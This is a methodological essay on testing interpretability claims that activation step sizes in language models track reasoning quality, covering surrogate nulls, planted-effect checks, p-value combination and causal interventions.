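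The paper contains evidence that size is not the whole explanation. Furuya and Tanimura replaced distance with cosine similarity, which ignores size, and got AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.19 for the Qwen3 models on school mathematics. Higher similarity means less change, so the score must be reversed to compare it with distance. Reversing it gives 0.81 to 0.84, about the same as the 0.79 to 0.82 for the average step size across all layers. Furuya and Tanimura instead took the low values before reversal as a sign that direction carries little of the signal.

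### Two surrogates that give misleading answers

Autocorrelation needs separate treatment, because the size of a step depends directly on it. For a stationary series with variance V and lag-one autocovariance C (the variance times the lag-one autocorrelation),

average squared step = 2V − 2C.

For activations, V and C are sums over all the dimensions.

Shuffling the activations in time leaves their variance, V, unchanged but brings the covariance between neighbouring activations, C, close to zero. If the autocorrelation is 0.6, the average squared step rises from 0.8V to 2V, or 2.5 times its real value. The same would happen in a trace that involved no reasoning, so a difference from the shuffled data shows only that neighbouring activations resemble each other.

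*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) relies on such a shuffle. The paper takes the activations for successive sentences and fits them with a model that switches between hidden states. In a reasoning model based on Llama-8B, shuffling the sentences lowered the persistence of those states from 7.82 to 3.05, but shuffling would lower persistence in almost any slowly changing series.

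Because phase randomisation keeps the autocorrelation, it hardly changes the average squared step. The earlier series (4, 2, 0, 2) and its phase-randomised surrogate (3.41, 0.59, 0.59, 3.41) both have an average squared step of 4, counting the step from the last value back to the first. With this statistic, the gap between surrogates of correct and incorrect traces would be almost exactly the same as the gap between the real traces, so the test would have no power, however large the real effect was.

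StALT averages the steps without squaring them, so the result does not carry over exactly. In the four-point series, the average unsquared step is 2 for the original and 1.41 for the surrogate. In general,

average step = √(average squared step) / √(1 + c²),

where c is the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by their average. If c falls from 0.3 in a real trace to 0.1 in its surrogate, the average step rises by only about 4%. Activations have many dimensions, so their steps should vary less in relative size than those of a single series, and a change this small is plausible. Whatever difference remains reflects how uneven the steps are, which is not what Furuya and Tanimura's claim is about.

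The formula applies well if StALT nearly always selects the same layer. But if the layer changes often, a surrogate could alter the selection and therefore the score, so the surrogates should reuse the layers selected in the real trace. Furuya and Tanimura could show which case applies by reporting the layers StALT selects.

Autocorrelation is therefore more another description of their finding than a competing explanation, because larger squared steps mean a larger variance, a lower autocorrelation, or both. Phase randomisation would suit a different claim, for example that correct traces contain sudden bursts of change that a linear process would not produce.

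### A table that contradicts its text

The formula also helps with an earlier study, *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Li, 2025), which used the average step size in a model's final layer and two other measures to predict the quality of the model's text. One outcome it predicted was log perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model.

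As a control, they shuffled the activations in time. The main text says this "drastically attenuates" the coefficient for step size, and the appendix says the coefficient fell to near zero and lost significance. But the appendix's table shows a change from −0.9589 to −0.5526, with both values marked as significant at p < 0.001, so shuffling did not remove the effect. The main results also give the unshuffled coefficient as +0.015, which has the sign their theory predicts, and the paper does not explain why the two tables disagree.

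After a shuffle, the average step depends almost entirely on the variance of the activations. The surviving coefficient therefore suggests that this variance is related to perplexity. Shuffling also changes the scale of the predictor, so the ratio of the coefficients (0.5526/0.9589, or 58%) does not measure how much of the effect variance explains.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the activations with random numbers. They report that this eliminated all significant associations, but their table marks three as significant, one of them at p < 0.001. Random numbers contain no information about the text, so something else, perhaps the number of tokens, may have influenced the measures.

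### From claim to test

1. State the claim precisely enough for the data to contradict it. Here it could be that, among attempts of similar length at the same problem, correct traces have larger steps, and that the gap is larger in the reasoning model than in its base model reading the same text.
2. List the rival explanations.
3. Choose a null for each rival, and calculate or simulate what it does to the statistic. This would have exposed both misleading surrogates in advance.
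4. Run the whole analysis on data with a planted effect of known size.
5. Run it on a system that lacks the claimed mechanism.
6. For each null, report the real gap minus the average gap in the surrogates, in the original units.

The first step guards against measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, an error that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes. For example, an AUROC across problems is the wrong measure for a claim about what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one.

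A researcher can plant an effect by first permuting the labels within each problem, which removes any real difference. The researcher then moves every activation in the traces now labelled "correct" 5% further from its trace's average, which makes every step in a given layer exactly 5% longer. The test's power is the share of repetitions in which it finds this effect, and it will be low if too few problems had mixed outcomes.

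Planting a nuisance effect is just as useful. Multiplying every activation in the "correct" traces by 1.05 also makes the steps 5% longer, but only because the activations are larger. The permutation test should detect this difference, and the activation-size null should account for all of it.

For the known negative, the researcher can run the analysis on a network with random weights, given the same traces. Testing the permutation method only on labels permuted the same way would reveal coding errors but not a badly chosen null, as with the replay detectors.

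Suppose the tests against difficulty, length and token types give p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. If the claim requires ruling out all three explanations, its p-value is the largest of the three, 0.30. Token types therefore remain a possible explanation, though this result doesn't show that they are the right one.

Fisher's method for combining independent p-values would give about 0.003 here, but a low combined value indicates only that at least one of the null hypotheses is false, and the claim requires all of them to be false. Using the largest p-value needs no correction for multiple tests. If one rival is true, its own test will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time, so all three tests will reject at most that often. This approach has lower power, since three independent tests with 80% power each will all reject only 51% of the time.

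Even three low p-values would not rule out a combination of rival explanations. Difficulty and length might each explain only part of the gap, so each separate test could reject its null even if the two together explain all of it. Only a null that preserves both can rule out their joint effect.

### The causal test

All these comparisons are correlational. Furuya and Tanimura's interventions changed how much reasoning a task seemed to require, but they also changed the text the model read or wrote. A better test would keep the text fixed and disrupt the reasoning, for example by blocking attention to an earlier result that the current calculation depends on. The control would block attention to an equally prominent but irrelevant number. If StALT tracks reasoning, it should fall more when the relevant result is blocked.

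Testing whether larger steps help the model answer correctly requires changing the steps themselves. A researcher could choose a vector v about a third as long as a typical step, then add it to one layer's activations at every other token and subtract it at the tokens in between. If v is unrelated to the model's own steps, this makes them about 20% longer. Adding v at every token is a closely matched null, because it moves each activation just as far but leaves the steps in that layer unchanged. Repeating the test with many vectors would show whether accuracy depends on step size or on the particular direction.

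Existing interventions show why such a null matters. Yuan and colleagues replaced activations in a 3-billion-parameter model with activations from correct traces, and accuracy fell from 65% to 35%. When they mixed the original and replacement activations equally, it fell to 0%. They conclude that the error signal is diagnostic and not causal. But the equal mixture did more damage than full replacement, which suggests that mixing itself disrupted the model. That disruption would hide any benefit from the correct activations. When Gjølbye and colleagues intervened along the direction that encoded difficulty, their path measures also did not change in proportion to the intervention's strength. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* reports more success with steering a model back towards the typical path of correct solutions when it strays. The null for that result would be to push the model equally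 hard, at the same moments, towards the typical path of randomly labelled solutions.
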